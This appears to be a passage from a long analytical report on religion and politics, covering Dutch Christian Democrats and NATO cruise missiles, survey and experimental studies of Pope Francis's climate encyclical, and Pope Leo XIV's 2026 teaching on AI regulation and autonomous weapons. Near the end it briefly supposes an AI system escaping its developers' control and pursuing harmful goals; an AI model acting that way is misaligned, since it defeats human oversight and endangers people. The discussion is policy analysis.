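On 12 December 1979 the NATO countries decided to place 572 American medium-range missiles in Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, in response to new Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at Western Europe. They also offered to negotiate with the Soviet Union over such weapons, so people called this the dual-track decision. The Dutch share was 48 cruise missiles.

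The CDA was badly placed to agree on this. It was still an alliance of three parties: the Catholic People's Party and two Protestant parties, the Anti-Revolutionary Party (ARP) and the Christian Historical Union (CHU). The three did not complete their merger until October 1980. The CDA governed with the VVD, a conservative liberal party, and together they held 77 of the 150 seats in the lower house, so a few defections could cost them their majority.

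Lucardie's survey of Dutch politics in 1979, *Greep uit de politieke gebeurtenissen in Nederland gedurende het jaar 1979*, reports that the ARP's party council rejected the missiles as contrary to the CDA's program, while the CHU backed the defense minister, Willem Scholten, a CHU member. A week before the NATO meeting, the lower house passed a Labour motion against producing the missiles and deploying them in the Netherlands. Ten CDA members voted for it against Scholten's advice, and most of the ARP's members in the CDA group were on that side.

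Politicians did not simply follow their churches. The CHU drew most of its voters from the Netherlands Reformed Church, whose synod had condemned nuclear weapons, yet it supported the minister. The ARP's voters came largely from other Reformed churches. Many in the ARP already thought the CDA too conservative and had been trying to delay the merger, so the missiles gave them another reason to resist it.

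Prime Minister Dries van Agt had already asked the allies to halve the number of missiles, and then to separate the decision to build them from the decision to deploy them, but they refused. The Wilson Center's *Explaining Dutch Reservations About NATO's 1979 Dual-Track Decision* explains that if he accepted the plan without conditions, he would lose enough CDA members to bring down his coalition, and that polls suggested a left-of-center government more critical of NATO would replace it. In early December he toured five allied capitals to explain this, telling Margaret Thatcher that "a mass psychotic movement" was washing over his country. His solution was to endorse the NATO plan but postpone the decision on the 48 Dutch missiles by two years.

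When Labour proposed a motion of censure on 19 December, none of the ten CDA dissenters supported it. Lucardie writes that they were disappointed with the government, but that nobody in the party wanted it to fall. The dissenters had influence over Van Agt because he believed they might bring about a left-wing cabinet. That prospect also limited what they were willing to do, so although they could make him delay, they would not remove him for refusing to reject the missiles.

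### The demonstrations and the delays

The IKV took the lead in organizing two mass demonstrations. About 400,000 people marched in Amsterdam in 1981. According to *Kruisraketten Ongewenst*, a thesis on the protests, about 550,000 people, almost 4 percent of the population, gathered in The Hague on 29 October 1983. The gathering remains one of the largest political demonstrations in Dutch history.

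Meanwhile the government had missed its own deadline, postponing the decision again in December 1981 because the superpowers had only just begun to negotiate. Van Agt was then governing with Labour and the center-left party D66 instead of the VVD, so the CDA dissenters were no longer the main obstacle. They became important again after Ruud Lubbers, also of the CDA, formed another coalition with the VVD in 1982. Time's *The Netherlands*, published before a vote due in June 1984, reported that the CDA's left wing, encouraged by the IKV, was ready to defect. A senior NATO diplomat feared that Lubbers would lose.

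A government task force reportedly considered 44 possible compromises. In June 1984 the cabinet chose to wait until November 1985 and to deploy the missiles if the Soviet Union had more SS-20s by then than in June 1984. Many peace campaigners had feared that the government would build the base at once, which would let it approve the missiles at any time without delaying their arrival. The Peace Calendar, a peace movement newspaper, welcomed the delay and the chance for a later government to refuse the missiles.

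*Cruise Missiles and the Western Party System* (*Armed Forces & Society*, 1986) gives a less favorable reading, describing the compromise as a complex decision aimed at eventual deployment while disarming the peace movement. Both readings could be right. The campaigners gained time, but the terms replaced a moral question about nuclear weapons with a count of Soviet missiles. A cross-pressured CDA member could vote in good conscience to give Moscow a last chance, but would then find it awkward to oppose deployment if Moscow didn't take it.

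In October 1985 Lubbers accepted a petition against the missiles with 3.7 million signatures, equal to a quarter of the population. The cabinet decided to deploy them anyway. That November, six CDA members voted against the government, which needed the support of small right-wing parties to defeat a Labour motion by 80 votes to 69, according to Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985). The motion would have passed if six more members had changed sides. Most of the small right-wing parties were orthodox Protestant, so Christian politicians helped to save the missile plan as well as to oppose it.

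Parliament gave final approval in February 1986 by 79 votes to 70, and the missiles were due from 1988, as Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported. In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which removed this class of weapon, and the missiles never reached the Netherlands.

Lubbers later claimed that he had expected something like this. In Never Was' *American Cruise Missiles Divide Europe* (2021), he recalls asking the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, to sound out Gorbachev in 1985. Gorbachev replied that he expected a deal with Reagan the following year and advised Lubbers to "get in the back of the line". Lubbers told this story in 2012, after the delay had turned out well. The late delivery date is consistent with his account, but it would also have suited any prime minister with a divided party.

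### CDA voters and public opinion

The historian Walter Laqueur blamed the Dutch delay on "Hollanditis", his 1981 name for an old national habit of neutrality that he thought might spread through Europe. *Voordat de bom(b) valt* (Tielen 2021), a thesis comparing the British and Dutch peace movements, reports two replies. Richard Eichenberg compared polls from several NATO countries in 1983 and found that Dutch opinion was not unusual and that support for NATO was high. He attributed the delay to fear of escalating protests and to division within the CDA. Remco van Diepen reached a similar conclusion in 2004, and saw division among the party's supporters as well as its politicians.

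That is reasonable evidence that CDA voters disagreed with one another, but it does not show how many changed their minds because of their churches. Nor do the signatures, because people who already opposed the missiles could sign without any influence from a church. Oegema and Klandermans interviewed 224 people for a study of the petition campaign and distinguished two kinds of failure, sympathizers who never signed and sympathizers who stopped sympathizing, which they called "erosion". A research summary on Grantome, a database of grants, describes surveys taken in four communities before and after the campaign. It suggests that support for a popular cause may fall as the cause becomes politicized, which could explain such losses.

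The Dutch campaign was exposed to this. *The political opportunity structure of the Dutch peace movement* describes how Labour opened itself to new protest movements just as they were growing. The IKV had welcomed contacts with sympathetic parties from the start, and Labour put forward the motions that CDA dissenters had to support or oppose. Critics who called the IKV left-wing could point to all this. But the IKV had kept its distance from the communists, and its demands had reached the CDA, which Labour could not have persuaded alone. A CDA member who agreed with the IKV could say he was listening to his church, even when he voted with the opposition.

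### How much the party system mattered

Britain is the most useful comparison because it faced the same NATO decision and had a large peace movement. Thatcher had an absolute majority and a fairly united party, so she could ignore the protests. Tielen concludes that the Dutch coalition system gave campaigners more openings and encouraged them to stay moderate, while the two-party system pushed British campaigners toward more radical action. In the United States, the Methodist bishops had a message close to the Dutch synod's, but no party in Congress depended on them.

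Coalition government alone does not explain the Dutch delay, because West Germany, Italy and Belgium also had coalitions that included Christian Democrats, and all three were deploying missiles by early 1986. The Dutch Christian Democrats, however, had a rebellious Protestant wing and had not yet completed their merger, while thousands of Dutch congregations were discussing nuclear weapons. The party system made a few dissenters powerful, and the churches' campaign helped to produce those dissenters and made it respectable for them to hold out.

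The campaign deepened a split in the CDA, a governing party of the right. Ten CDA members opposed their minister in 1979 and six opposed their government in 1985, but they never brought down a cabinet. The delay lasted from December 1979 to November 1985. Combined with the late delivery date, it was just long enough to keep the missiles out. If the Dutch had deployed the missiles when their neighbors did, the treaty would still have removed them a few years later.

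## Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical and American opinion on climate change

Researchers had to reconstruct the effect of the American bishops' 1983 letter from polls designed for other purposes. They knew in advance about *Laudato si'* ("Praised Be to You"), the encyclical on the environment that Pope Francis published on 18 June 2015, and could plan surveys around it. *Polarized U.S. publics, Pope Francis, and climate change* (Landrum and Vasquez, 2020) reviews the surveys that American scholars conducted around its release. These surveys are the best available measurements of how a pope's position affects opinion on an issue that already divides the parties. Their results seem to contradict one another, largely because the researchers compared different groups of people.

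### What Francis asked for

Francis wrote that there was "a very solid scientific consensus" that the climate was warming, and he called for policies to cut carbon dioxide emissions drastically within a few years. He expected poorer harvests, rising seas and more extreme weather, with the worst harm falling on poor countries and poor people. He therefore considered protecting nature a religious duty, not "an optional or a secondary aspect" of Christian life. *Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans* (Myers, Roser-Renouf and colleagues, 2017) quotes passages in which he told citizens to press their governments for stricter rules and praised consumer boycotts for changing how businesses operate.

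Little of this was new to the American bishops, who had argued in 2001 that climate change would hurt the poor and powerless most. But an encyclical has far more authority than a statement from a bishops' conference. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, note that the Church expects faithful Catholics to sincerely embrace an encyclical's teaching, although some of its more specific assertions may be prudential judgements. A Catholic could therefore accept a duty to care for creation and still dispute what Francis wrote about carbon emissions.

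### A divided flock and a popular pope

Pew Research Center's *Catholics Divided Over Global Warming* reports on a survey of 5,122 adults, including 1,016 Catholics, that ended eleven days before the encyclical's release. Catholics as a whole held about the same views as other Americans and divided by party in the same way.

| View of global warming, May–June 2015 | Catholic Democrats | Catholic Republicans |
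|---|---|---|
| The Earth is getting warmer | 85% | 51% |
| Human activity is the cause | 62% | 24% |
| It is a very serious problem | 64% | 24% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether humans are causing global warming was 38 points among Catholics and 42 points among the whole public, so sharing a church had done little to narrow it. Opinion was also changing before Francis published the encyclical. Between 2013 and 2015, the share who called warming a very serious problem rose by 20 points among Catholic Democrats and by 10 among Catholic Republicans, which widened the gap between them from 30 points to 40. Any claim that Francis later raised concern or widened the gap has to account for this trend.

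Francis was popular with Catholics in both parties. PRRI's *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics* puts his favorability in 2015 at 95 percent among Catholic Democrats and 90 percent among Catholic Republicans. Both ratings were higher than Leo's at a similar point, and the gap between them was smaller. However, only 53 percent of Catholics told Pew that Francis was doing an excellent or good job on environmental issues, and 18 percent had no opinion. A quarter of conservative Catholics already thought him too liberal.

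### Who heard about the encyclical

*Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) drew on telephone interviews with 2,755 adults, including an oversample of Catholics, between 12 June and 2 July 2015. About half the interviews took place in the week before the encyclical's release and the rest in the two weeks after it. Before the release, 16 percent of people had heard that Francis planned an encyclical on the environment. Afterwards, 29 percent had heard that he had issued one.

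Catholics were somewhat better informed. In a mid-July survey by the research center NORC, which Li and colleagues cite, 40 percent of Catholics knew of the encyclical, but only 23 percent of those, or about 9 percent of all Catholics, had heard about it at Mass. Few priests preached on either the encyclical or the bishops' 1983 letter, and a similar share of parishioners in Richmond had learned of the letter from the pulpit.

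Most people who knew about the encyclical must therefore have learned of it somewhere else, often from news coverage that also quoted its critics. Peggy Noonan wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the pope was acting on "unsettled science", and the radio host Rush Limbaugh and others saw Marxism in the encyclical. Two prominent Catholic Republicans had objected before the release. Jeb Bush, who was running for president, said he did not get his economic policy from the pope, and Rick Santorum, a former senator, recommended "leaving science to scientists". Neither denied that Francis was an authority on faith. In effect, they told other Catholic Republicans that they could respect him and still ignore him on climate change. Democrats and environmental groups welcomed the encyclical, so the cues from party leaders were clear and opposed.

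### Hearing about it and being polarized

Li and colleagues measured concern with an index of three questions: how serious climate change was, whether humans were causing it, and whether most scientists believed it was happening. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned than liberals who had not, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than those who had not. The same pattern appeared when people judged whether climate change would hurt the poor more than the better off, and it held for both Catholics and non-Catholics. The effects were small, and across the whole sample, people who had heard of the encyclical were no more concerned than people who had not.

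Li and colleagues concluded that the message had backfired with conservatives. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to hear about the encyclical. People who closely follow arguments about climate change were more likely to hear about it, and they probably already held stronger views.

A made-up example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose there are 100 liberals and 100 conservatives, and that 35 in each group follow climate politics closely. On a ten-point scale of concern, the attentive liberals score 9 and the other liberals 7, while the attentive conservatives score 1 and the other conservatives 3. The pope then publishes an encyclical, and nobody changes their mind. In each group, 21 of the 35 attentive people hear about it, but only 9 of the other 65 do. A researcher who interviews everyone afterwards gets these averages:

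| | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard of the encyclical (30 in each group) | 8.4 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| Had not heard of it (70 in each group) | 7.4 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Everyone, before and after | 7.7 | 2.3 | 5.4 |

The gap between liberals and conservatives is two points wider among people who have heard of the encyclical, but the pope has had no effect, and the difference comes entirely from who heard about him. Li and colleagues controlled for education and for the kind of news people watch, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because two people who watch the same channel may care about climate change to very different degrees.

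One remedy is to compare everyone interviewed before the release with everyone interviewed after it, whether or not they had heard of the encyclical. But awareness rose by only 13 percentage points between the two groups, so even a large change among the newly aware would hardly show in the average.

The other remedy is to interview the same people twice. Li and colleagues recognized the problem and examined 602 people who had answered both before and after the release. Of these, 175 learned about the encyclical between the two surveys, and they did not become significantly more polarized on climate change. Their earlier answers predicted their later ones very well. A group of 175 is too small to rule out a slight backlash, but the clearest sign of one in the main survey could be due only to the kind of sorting in the example.

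### The pope's credibility on climate change

The panel did support another of Li and colleagues' findings, which concerned Francis's credibility when he spoke about "moral obligations to address climate change". In the main survey, conservative Catholics who knew of the encyclical rated him as less credible than conservative Catholics who did not, while liberal Catholics who knew of it rated him as more credible than those who did not. People in the panel also seemed to adjust their view of his credibility to suit their politics. Conservative Catholics may have been less willing to mark him down than other conservatives were. If so, belonging to his Church modestly helped his credibility with them.

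Asheley Landrum and four colleagues studied the same 602 people in *Processing the papal encyclical through perceptual filters* (2017). They found that the encyclical had no direct effect on beliefs about how serious climate change was or how it affected the poor. Any influence came indirectly, through the pope's credibility: people who found him credible on climate change were more likely to accept what he said about it. Among those who knew of the encyclical, his credibility depended on their ideology. It rose most among liberals. "The Pope excited his base", Landrum said in *Pope’s Encyclical Boosted His Credibility on Climate Change, Especially Among Liberals*, a press release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, where the team worked.

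This is a persuasive description, but the direction of causation is harder to establish. People tend to find a speaker credible when he agrees with them, so some who accepted the message may have rated Francis highly because they already shared his view. It is clearer that his personal popularity did little to keep people from rejecting his message. A conservative Catholic could still like the pope but decide that the climate was outside his competence, as critics of the 1983 letter had decided that missiles were outside the bishops' competence.

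### Catholics who went to Mass every week

Schonfeld and Winter-Levy reached a more hopeful conclusion. They used a different panel, in which researchers at Yale and George Mason universities surveyed the same people online in early March 2015 and again in October. About 885 respondents answered the questions needed for the analysis. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy looked at who went to church at least once a week rather than who had heard of the encyclical, assuming that Catholics who went that often were the most likely to encounter the pope's message and take it seriously. This avoids the worst of the selection problem, since people do not become weekly churchgoers because they have strong views on the climate.

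Schonfeld and Winter-Levy mainly measured whether respondents thought Congress, President Obama, companies and citizens should do more or less about global warming, on a scale from 1 to 5. The association between weekly church attendance and movement toward action was 0.27 points greater among Catholics than among non-Catholics, a statistically significant difference. This figure compares the effect of attendance in the two groups, not how far churchgoing Catholics moved. The published coefficients imply that Catholics who attended weekly Mass moved about 0.2 points further toward action than other Catholics, and less than 0.1 points further than non-Catholics who seldom went to church. Part of the 0.27-point difference arises because less observant Catholics moved slightly less toward action than similar non-Catholics did. Support for action also rose in the rest of the panel, and Schonfeld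 and Winter-Levy suggest that Francis may have influenced those people too.

The other results point the same way but are less certain. Churchgoing Catholics became more likely to regard global warming as a religious issue. Among the 181 people who had doubted in March that warming was happening, Catholics who attended Mass weekly moved furthest toward believing it. Neither result met the usual test of statistical significance. If Catholics were as common among the doubters as in the whole panel, only about 45 of the doubters were Catholic, and fewer attended Mass weekly.

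Schonfeld and Winter-Levy also asked whether support for action depended more on believing that warming was real or on seeing it as a religious issue. Churchgoing Catholics who had become surer that warming was real tended to want more action. Support changed much less among those who had come to see it as a religious issue. This is some evidence against the view that a church persuades best when it speaks about morals and leaves facts to others. But the test only compares changes over the same seven months, so it cannot show which came first. Someone might decide that the government should act and then feel surer of the science. It would therefore be unwise to advise bishops to preach about climate science based on this result.

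Schonfeld and Winter-Levy adjusted for party but did not report separate results for Catholic Republicans and Catholic Democrats, so it is unclear whether the gap between them narrowed or widened. People who attended weekly Mass trusted Francis on global warming only a little more than everyone else did (2.83 against 2.53 on a four-point scale), and the difference could be due to chance. Their views may have changed because they heard more about the subject, which is also the most likely reason that the most committed Catholics turned against military spending in 1984.

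### From opinion to action

Myers and colleagues used the same panel, with a sample of 905, to test whether Francis had led people to act. They measured exposure in detail, asking about news coverage, discussion at church and whether people had read any of the encyclical. They then examined whether exposure strengthened the link between caring about climate change and acting on it.

Among people who were already very concerned about climate change, those who had heard more from the pope were more likely to reward companies that were reducing global warming and to be willing to join a campaign. There was weaker evidence that they also avoided companies that opposed such steps. The relationship with contacting a government official, which takes more effort, was too weak to count as evidence. People with little prior concern did not respond to the pope's message.

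Across the whole panel, these measures changed little. The share who had boycotted a company rose from 19.6 to 21.9 percent, the share who had contacted an official went from 9.0 to 8.8 percent, and average willingness to join a campaign did not change. People also partly choose their exposure, as they do their awareness, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be correlational. They reduced the problem by accounting for what each person had been doing in March, which Li and colleagues could not do in their main survey.

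### Experiments with the pope's name

An experiment avoids self-selection because the researcher decides who hears from the pope. Myrick and Comfort (2019), in *The Pope, Politics, and Climate Change*, gave 415 people a news story about climate change or poverty that either featured Francis or left him out. Catholic Democrats supported climate policy more strongly when he appeared, but Catholic independents supported it less, and independents in general had more negative attitudes after reading about him. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes a pope will win over independents. But only about 100 people read each version, so the groups of Catholic independents and Catholic Democrats must have been small.

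Larger experiments found more favorable effects. In a national sample of 1,212 adults, brief exposure to Pope Francis made people, particularly Republicans, more likely to see climate change as a moral issue. It also made Democrats more likely to feel personally responsible for climate change.

The most useful experiment for judging religious authority involved 1,400 American Catholics. Some read a message about climate change from Francis, and the others read a similar message from unnamed environmental leaders, so differences between the groups mostly reflect who the message came from. Those who read the pope's version agreed more strongly that climate change was a moral issue (an average of 4.29 against 4.13 on a five-point scale). They were also slightly more likely to accept that humans were causing it (63 percent against 58) and slightly more supportive of further government action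 (3.68 against 3.60), but both differences could easily be due to chance.

The averages hide a split between Francis's supporters and his critics. About four in five of these Catholics thought he was leading the Church in the right direction. The rest thought he was on the wrong track, and mentioning him rather than unnamed leaders made them less likely to accept that humans cause climate change and less willing to support government action. The Italian experiment on basic income had found a similar backlash. Republican and conservative Catholics were more likely than others to disapprove of his leadership, but conservatives as a whole did not react significantly worse to his name than other Catholics did. The backlash therefore came from his critics in the Church rather than from conservatives in general.

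### Why the studies disagree

Separating the effect of awareness from the effect of the pope's message resolves some of the disagreement. The surveys that linked awareness of the encyclical to polarization compared self-selected groups, those who had heard of it and those who had not. When Li and colleagues tracked the same individuals over time, most of that polarization on climate change itself disappeared. The experiments assigned people at random, and the larger ones found either gains on both sides or a backlash only among people who already disapproved of Francis.

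Timing probably matters too. Li and colleagues finished interviewing two weeks after the release, when Republican politicians and commentators were attacking the encyclical, and they suggested that opinion might move once the news became less contentious. The Yale and George Mason researchers went back to their panel in October, after Francis had toured the United States to heavy and often friendly coverage. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy attribute the change among churchgoers to the encyclical, but they cannot separate its effect from that of the visit with their data.

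The researchers also measured different things. It is easier to persuade someone that climate change is a moral issue than that humans cause it or that Congress should act. A Republican can agree that damaging the planet is wrong without rejecting his party's position on coal. In the largest experiment on Catholics, participants' views shifted reliably only on the moral question. In 2015 surveys of the general public, the share who saw climate change as a moral issue also rose clearly, while support for national policy changed only slightly.

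In an experiment, participants see the message for a few minutes without a rebuttal. Outside experiments, most Americans never heard of the encyclical, and conservatives who did were likely to hear Jeb Bush's or Rush Limbaugh's objections as well. Experiments are therefore better for learning how a pope's words can affect opinion on their own, while surveys are better for learning their effect after politicians have replied.

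Landrum and Vasquez reviewed this work and found strong evidence that conservatives and liberals responded differently to Francis, and weaker evidence of a small, perhaps temporary rise in concern across the public. The evidence for a divided response is strongest on the pope's credibility, and much thinner on whether he made conservatives less worried about the climate. There is also no good evidence that he narrowed the gap between Catholic Democrats and Catholic Republicans, as many of his admirers had hoped he would.

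### Predicting the response on a newer issue

In 2015, Catholic Republicans already had opinions on climate change, arguments for them, and politicians they trusted who repeated those arguments. They would have less to defend on an issue the parties have not yet taken up. A pope might then persuade more people than Francis did, and fewer would have a reason to question his competence. The climate studies cannot show how many more people he might persuade, because all their participants had lived through years of party conflict over the subject. Even in Italy, where the question about basic income did not set Francis against any politician, the average gain was small.

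Other findings should carry over more easily to nuclear weapons and AI, because they depend less on party. Most Catholics will not hear about an encyclical at Mass unless their priests preach on it. A pope's general popularity is a poor guide to his credibility on a technical subject. Many people have no opinion of him on such a subject until a politician or commentator offers one. If Republican leaders respond first and tell Catholics that the pope does not understand the subject, the issue could quickly come to resemble climate change.

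The people Francis moved to act already cared about climate change, and by 2015 most such people were Democrats. His encouragement therefore increased activism without making the cause less partisan. On an issue that still worries people in both parties, the same encouragement would mobilize Republicans as well.

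## What the Vatican has asked for on artificial intelligence

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), to AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026 and published it ten days later. In the encyclical and later speeches, he has called for strong regulation, independent oversight and steps toward banning weapons that can kill without a human decision. These measures would limit how people use AI more than how fast companies develop it.

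### From private talks to an encyclical

Vatican officials began by talking with the people who build AI. At the Minerva Dialogues, held yearly in Rome, scientists, executives and lawyers from the technology world meet theologians and Church officials. Pope Francis told the group in March 2023 that AI could do good if its developers consistently acted ethically. He warned against letting algorithms judge people by their past behavior, because people can change.

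In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics think tank, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which asked companies to commit publicly to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The first signatories included Microsoft, IBM and the Italian government. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023, and leaders of several Asian religions signed in 2024 at a ceremony in Hiroshima. But the Rome Call is voluntary, and its principles are so broad that a company could sign without changing any of its products.

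By the end of his life, Francis was calling for an international treaty on AI and saying that politicians must make sure humans, not machines, decide when to use weapons, according to the Associated Press' *Pope Leo XIV flags AI impact on kids' intellectual and spiritual development*. In June 2024, he told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova* ("Ancient and New"), a long note comparing human and artificial intelligence. It discusses schools, health care, work and war, and warns against lethal autonomous weapons. It calls for regulation at several levels of society, in line with subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do themselves. Paragraph 101 notes that some AI researchers fear an "existential risk" to entire regions or to humanity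 itself, and says the danger "demands serious attention".

Cardinal Robert Prevost became Pope Leo XIV that May and explained his choice of name partly by pointing to AI. Leo XIII had led the Church during the Industrial Revolution and made workers' rights a priority. In his 1891 encyclical *Rerum novarum* ("Of New Things"), he defended private property against the socialists but also insisted on a living wage and the right of workers to form associations. American conservatives and liberals can both find something to like in that document, which makes it a useful precedent for a pope who wants a hearing from both parties. Leo XIV signed his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum* (Holy See Press Office, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The Vatican also created its own AI commission the same month.

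### What Leo means by "disarming" AI

In the encyclical, Leo denies that AI is morally neutral and treats data as a shared good. According to a later Associated Press summary, he mainly asked for robust regulation and for developers to work for the common good rather than for profit.

Pope Leo XIV's most quoted demand is that AI "needs to be disarmed", a phrase he used when he presented the encyclical in person on 25 May. According to The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026), he said he had been convinced of this by conversations with industry leaders, including "very troubling voices" who warned of autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance.

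Pope Leo's explanations suggest that his call to "disarm" AI is narrower than a call to dismantle it altogether, though someone who saw only the headline could read the arms-control term that way. When he returned to the idea in October, he was discussing decisions that put lives at risk, and he then appealed for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Disarming AI therefore means, at a minimum, taking such decisions away from machines. The word also fits Leo's view that competition over AI is dangerous in itself, but a ban on certain weapons would not stop companies or governments from racing to build more powerful systems.

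Leo has also worried about human control outside war. In a July message to a United Nations summit on AI in Geneva, he said that "the loss of human agency in critical areas" had helped prompt the encyclical (quoted in Mercy World, 2026). According to TGCOM24's *Papa Leone XIV*, he said the speed of innovation raises the question of whether people will be able to control these machines in future or will become victims of their own inventions. He was also troubled that AI is concentrated among large economic and technological powers that governments struggle to control.

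Monopoly and loss of control are separate problems. A government might break up a monopoly and still be left with several companies building systems that nobody can control. Or one company might build a perfectly obedient system and use it to dominate everyone else. Independent oversight could help with both problems, provided the overseers have the technical skill to recognize an unsafe system and the legal power to stop a rich company from using it.

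### The address of 30 October 2026

Leo set out his requests most systematically at a Vatican meeting of AI researchers on 30 October. The Pontifical Academy for Life held the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, an American organization that asked laboratories in a 2023 open letter to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The participants included academics from Berkeley and MIT, according to Aleteia's *Armes autonomes, droit des robots* (2026). Leo told them that people know which direction they should take but are not yet doing enough to move forward.

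He offered five considerations, which Mediafax's *Papa Leon al XIV-lea, avertisment privind inteligența artificială* summarizes from the Vatican's own news service.

- The future of AI is not fixed. People are responsible for directing its development and for rejecting applications they judge dangerous.
- Machines are tools and not persons. Giving them rights or legal personality could blur human responsibility and leave the victims of a bad decision facing an impersonal entity.
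- People must never delegate certain decisions to machines. Decisions about life, liberty and the use of force need human oversight that is effective, informed and responsible.
- AI should serve the common good, and its benefits should not go only to a privileged minority.
- The world needs institutions that can turn ethical principles into concrete rules.

Leo called the last of these the "most urgent". The Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* reports his view that the principles are already known but the international institutions to put them into practice are missing. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and "clear mechanisms of accountability", so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy if it harms them. These requests go well beyond the Rome Call, under which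 companies judged their own conduct.

His examples of decisions that people must not delegate were placing someone on a target list and entering someone in a border-control database. In both, he said, a human being risks becoming a mere piece of information. An officer with twenty seconds to approve each name on a machine-made target list is overseeing the machine in some sense, but he does not meet the requirement that oversight be informed, because he knows almost nothing about the people named.

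Leo encouraged the governments due to meet in Geneva in November to take steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these weapons there for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which requires consensus, so a single military power can block a ban. A government can also accept Leo's principle and still oppose a treaty. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons already required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Similarly, Reagan's officials agreed with the American bishops in 1983 that nobody should deliberately attack civilians, but continued building nuclear missiles.

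### Refusing some uses without asking for a pause

The five considerations do not include a request to pause AI development, although one of the meeting's hosts had become famous for making one. Leo spoke of rejecting dangerous applications, which is a limit on use. A laboratory could still train a more powerful model under such a rule, as long as nobody used it for a forbidden purpose, whereas a pause would prohibit the training regardless of the model's purpose.

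The nuclear freeze was much closer to a pause, but people wanted warheads only for war or deterrence, so the freeze's supporters had no benefits to protect. Leo's fourth consideration assumes that AI brings benefits worth sharing, which a general halt would also delay.

Leo may have gone a little further. Head Topics' *Leone XIV e l'etica dell'IA* reports that he prefers a reliable system that serves people to an extraordinarily powerful one whose effects cannot be predicted or controlled. The article is a weak source (it calls the pope "Leopoldo"), and the other accounts of the speech do not mention the remark. If he made it, the remark would be a reason to hold back some systems because of their power, before anyone has chosen a use for them. It would also resemble the burden of proof that the American bishops set for anyone defending limited nuclear war. A regulator could apply the same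 test by refusing to approve a system until its developer had shown that its effects were predictable. Leo would still need to say who decides, how much proof is enough and what happens to a system that fails.

### How much of the teaching binds Catholics

The encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* has more authority than any earlier Vatican document on AI. A commentary also titled *Magnifica Humanitas* contrasts the encyclical with *Antiqua et nova*, which Vatican departments issued, and argues that Leo has now given the subject the full authority of Catholic social teaching. Catholic politicians can't easily dismiss the encyclical as a committee's opinion, as they could a letter from some of their own country's bishops.

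Still, Leo states in it that the Church offers no final opinion on many concrete questions. Francis wrote much the same in paragraph 61 of *Laudato si'*, adding that the Church should encourage honest debate among experts. The American bishops made a similar concession when they ranked their claims in 1983.

On AI, this seems to leave the moral rules firm but the policies open to debate. A Catholic senator who accepts the encyclical could hardly argue that a machine should decide whom to kill, but she could argue that an international agency would be slow or that hostile governments would ignore a treaty. The October address doesn't settle such questions either, since a speech to researchers carries less authority than an encyclical. Leo's call for new institutions, which he considers his most urgent request, is therefore among those Catholics are freest to dispute.

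In August, Pope Leo XIV spoke to the International Catholic Legislators Network, whose annual meeting had the theme "Human Dignity and Artificial Intelligence: Challenges, Chances and Control". In *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting* (2026), he called AI "one of the defining questions of our age". Legislators would have to turn his principles into law, and Catholic legislators may feel some obligation to try.

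### Is the message too general?

People can endorse independent oversight without knowing what they have agreed to, because the overseer could be a UN agency with inspectors or a panel that a company appoints and pays. In October Leo said that institutions were the missing piece, but the reports of his speech do not describe one. The American bishops were more specific about nuclear weapons, so anyone could check whether a senator had voted for a test ban or a halt to new systems, which is much easier than checking whether a politician has voted against accountability.

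Vagueness helps a speaker who wants to be heard by both parties. Leo has given Catholics less reason to complain of meddling in technical affairs than the American bishops did. But if he never backs a particular bill or treaty, politicians in both parties can praise him without acting.

People who fear that AI could cause human extinction have a different reason to be dissatisfied. They worry that a system could escape its makers' control, and Leo's most concrete request, the ban on autonomous weapons, would do little to prevent that, because it could happen in a laboratory to a system that was never connected to a weapon. His insistence that machines are tools may also sound complacent to them, because a system doesn't have to be a person, or have any inner life, to pursue a goal that harms people. But Leo's point is about who is to blame, and they can use it to argue that developers must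 be responsible for what their machines do, since the machines can't be.

The Vatican has acknowledged the danger. *Antiqua et nova* explicitly mentions extinction, and Leo has asked whether people will remain able to control what they invent. But neither has proposed a limit on the power of new systems to match that concern, at least in the requests that have drawn the most attention.

Leo still has good reason to concentrate on present harms. A pope doesn't need a forecast to object when a machine puts a person on a target list, and the Church has taught about war and work for much longer than about computers. Forecasts of extinction depend on technical judgements over which researchers disagree. If Leo rested his argument on them, his critics could say that he lacked the expertise, as they said of Francis on the climate. Some of the institutions that could deal with present harms, such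 as inspectors with access to laboratories, would also be needed to prevent a catastrophe. But they could prevent one only if they had the power to stop a system before its developer finished building it, and Leo has not yet clearly asked for them to have that power.

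## How American parties and voters received Pope Leo's teaching on AI

Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica humanitas* at a bad time for reaching Republicans. The month before, he had quarreled publicly with President Donald Trump over the war with Iran, and most Republicans had sided with Trump. Most Republicans also thought AI was advancing too quickly, so many who disagreed with the pope about the war must have shared his worry about AI. Whether they would listen to him about AI depended partly on which issue they associated with him.

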